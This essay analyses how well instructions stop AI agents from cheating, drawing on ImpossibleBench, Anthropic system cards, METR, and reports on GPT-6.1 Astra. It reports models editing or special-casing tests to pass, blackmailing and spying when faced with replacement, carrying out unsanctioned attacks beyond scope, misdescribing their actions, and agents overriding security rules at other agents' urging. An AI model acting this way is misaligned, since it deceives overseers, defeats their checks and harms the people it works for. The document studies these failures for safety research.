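Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, which every prompt had forbidden in capital letters. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, many of which did not involve editing the tests and so did not break the ban as worded.

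A pass doesn't always prove bad intent. When a test contradicts a description, a programmer might reasonably conclude that the description is out of date. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one of its passes as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. This objection is weaker for the conflicting version, where the test suite contradicts itself.

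### Why the same instruction works so unevenly

On the short problems, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts that all banned changes to the tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, and the second left out the request to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of cases with each of these two prompts, so the request to pass the tests was not the main cause of the cheating.

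The third prompt told the model to look for flawed tests and explain them, and said that a correct program mattered more than passing the tests. The strictest prompt told it to stop if it found a flawed test and not to change the code to pass it. With this prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from as high as 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%. The wording of the prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original, solvable problems.

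On the short problems, the fall from 92% to 1% is a drop of 7.0 in log-odds. On the software repairs, a similar change of wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%, a drop of only 0.5. If the instruction had had the same effect in log-odds there, the rate would have fallen to about 0.2%. So we can't explain the results by saying that GPT-5 is obedient and other models are not.

One likely reason is that an instruction about flawed tests has no effect until the model notices that a test is flawed. In the short problems, the function is small and the prompt contains both the description and the tests, whereas in a software repair the agent has to find the contradiction among many files. Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to detect cheating in the finished transcripts. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs,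 so the contradictions seem harder to recognise in the repairs.

The agent also needs an alternative to cheating. The strict prompt included an instruction to stop, but the standard setup kept returning failed submissions and required the agent to continue. Letting GPT-5 report the fault and finish cut its cheating from 54% to 9%, a far bigger change than the stricter wording had made. Part of this drop occurred because an agent that has finished has no further chances to cheat, but a deployer still gets less cheating, and the loss in ordinary performance was fairly small.

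Neither explanation accounts for the gap between GPT-5 at 1% and o3 at 33%, since both models had the same problems and prompt. The difference may come from training. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, fine-tuned o3 on different assumptions about what the user and developer wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed.

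A model can keep a trained habit despite an instruction against it if training rewarded the habit even when instructions forbade it. GPT-5's training may have penalised forbidden shortcuts more often than o3's did, but ImpossibleBench can't test this.

GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained with the long reinforcement learning used for reasoning models, provides a little more evidence. It cheated in only 13 transcripts on the conflicting software repairs across two setups, or about 2% of attempts if each task ran once per setup. But GPT-4.1 is also a weaker agent, so it may have cheated less because it lacked the skill.

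Removing the opportunity to cheat worked more reliably than telling models not to. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero in every model but also lowered performance on solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved that performance and greatly reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them. It had less effect on models that cheated in other ways.

### Anthropic's tests from 2025 to 2026

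ImpossibleBench compares models at one moment. To find out whether training has made instructions more effective, we need to run the same test on successive models. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, come closest to doing this.

Anthropic reported in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes wrote code that returned the expected test values directly, usually after several attempts to solve the problem properly had failed. User testing missed this behaviour because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic traced it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning and reduced it before launch by changing the training. For cases where it persisted, the company recommended monitoring and a system prompt asking for general solutions.

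The Claude 4 system card, published in May 2025, describes a test in which Anthropic asked models to write a function that calculates integrals. The fourth of the supplied test cases expected 0.152621, but the right answer is about 0.8427. Given a plain request, Claude Opus 4 added a special case for the faulty test, though it also mentioned that the test looked wrong. When Anthropic told the models in a longer request not to hard-code test cases and to report any incorrect tests, Claude Opus 4 reported the fault and kept its correct solution. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still special-cased the test when given instructions of this kind.

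Anthropic presents this as a notable improvement in how well the model responds to such instructions. The example is clear, but it covers only one task, with one transcript per condition.

Rates are available for two models from 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The tests used impossible coding problems and impossible tasks on a computer's graphical interface:

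| Test | Model | No instruction against hacking | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling the models not to cheat reduced hacking on coding problems by 17% in the older model and 47% in the newer one, which are drops of 0.3 and 0.9 in log-odds. On computer use tasks, the older model hacked more with the instruction than without it, while the newer one hacked much less.

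Both tests therefore suggest that instructions had become more effective, but the samples may be small. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5 percentage points, which would fit 40 attempts per condition. If so, the instruction prevented three hacks in Opus 4.6 and seven in Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also more capable and may be better at recognising that a task is impossible, which would make the instruction more effective even if the model were no more inclined to obey.

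These rates can't be combined with the 2025 comparison into a single series. *Reward Hacking* lists the two 2026 models side by side, so they presumably took the same test. The 2025 example shares only the general design of that test, and the tasks, the wording of the instruction and the scoring may all have changed. Anthropic (2025) also evaluated reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models released in between, so these results are only some of the company's results on reward hacking.

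The trend is harder to follow in the latest of these cards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, because it has no separate section on reward hacking and reports a different measure. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies included attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately.

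The evidence suggests a modest but real improvement, and I see no sign that telling models not to cheat now prevents nearly all cheating on tasks that can't be done honestly. How often models cheat without such an instruction also depends heavily on the test. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, compared with 45% on Anthropic's coding problems.

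### Prohibitions on harming people

A model might take a ban on blackmail more seriously than a ban on cheating on a test, which is a milder offence. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for a model deliberately choosing a harmful action to reach its goal. The researchers gave models control of email and access to confidential information at fictional companies, then created an obstacle, such as a plan to replace the model.

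Models from every major developer tested chose harmful actions in at least some cases, according to an Anthropic excerpt in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). These actions included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, steps that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic judged from the models' reasoning that they chose these actions deliberately.

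The researchers also added explicit prohibitions, such as rules against endangering people or using personal information as leverage. Harmful choices became less common but did not stop, even though these rules were far more specific than "please do not cheat" and the models' makers had also trained them to avoid the banned acts.

The main objection is that the scenarios are contrived. The researchers showed the model both the threat and a way to counter it, and left it few other options. A real inbox is full of irrelevant messages, and a real company has many ways to resolve a dispute. The models may also have recognised the setup as a test or treated it as fiction, and acted out the story they thought was expected. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

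These objections mean the rates can't predict how often a deployed model will blackmail anyone. They matter less when judging whether an explicit prohibition is reliable. A prohibition meant to hold in all circumstances should hold in strange ones too, so a violation there is evidence that it is unreliable, unless the model broke it only because it knew the people involved weren't real.

### Newer agents and the limits of their tasks

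In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. METR thinks prompts and the exact task wording can affect the rate, but did not publish a comparison of wordings for this model.

The cheating was frequent enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR measures a task's length by the hours it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

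METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that training had taught the model to avoid detection. The same problem affects any test of a prohibition, since detected cheating might fall because the model cheats less or because it hides cheating better. ImpossibleBench avoids this for test-passing because a model can pass its tests only by cheating, but most real tasks have no such check.

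OpenAI then decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and did not always describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

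Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain described balancing persistence with staying within scope as difficult. This may be because both depend on the same training. Rewarding an agent for pushing through obstacles could teach it to treat a missing permission the same way, unless the reward also distinguishes missing permissions from other obstacles.

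The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier tested the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated security exercises. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it continued even after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. In its reasoning, the model sometimes acknowledged that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not expressly forbidden.

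The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and awareness of the simulation may have affected its behaviour. The 29.2% figure doesn't measure the effect of the scope instruction, which would require comparing otherwise identical runs with and without it. The model's reasoning is still informative, because the model correctly identified the rule and then argued for ignoring it, so a clearer rule would not address the problem.

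### One failure in a hundred

Suppose that an instruction works so well that an agent breaks it in only 1% of tasks, as GPT-5 did with the strictest prompt on the short problems. The chance of no failure in one task is 0.99. If the tasks are independent, the chance of no failure in 500 tasks is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 1 − 0.007 = 99.3%

The average number of failures is five. To keep the chance of any failure in 500 tasks below 1%, the failure rate per task would have to be about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000.

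Cheating rates measured on impossible tasks overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are sound. Suppose that 1% of a company's tasks contain a faulty test and that the agent cheats on 20% of those, as Claude Mythos Preview did with the instruction. The agent would then cheat on 0.2% of all tasks, and the chance of at least one cheat in 500 tasks would be 63%. Without the instruction, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible tasks, which would raise that chance to 85%. The instruction roughly halves the number of cheats, but a company running this many tasks should still expect one eventually.

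Much lower rates also add up in a widely used product. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 attempted circumvention in at most 0.01% of replies. At that upper limit, the chance of at least one attempt is 5% over 500 replies and 99% over about 46,000. An agent can produce many replies in a single task.

In practice, failures are probably not independent, because they tend to have common causes. If one company in ten has a badly maintained set of tests on which the agent cheats in 10% of tasks, and the agent never cheats at the other nine, the average rate is still 1%, but a pilot at any of those nine would find no cheating. A company picked at random then has only about a 10% chance of seeing any cheating in 500 tasks, while an affected company would see about 50 cases.

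One failure can also lead to another. An agent is more likely to cheat just after an honest attempt has failed. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting software repairs from 33% to 38%. Agents that work together can influence one another too. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which Eastern Eye reports involved more than 1,000 agents, some agents took messages from others as permission to override their security rules, as noted earlier. Multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of agents would not have predicted such an event.
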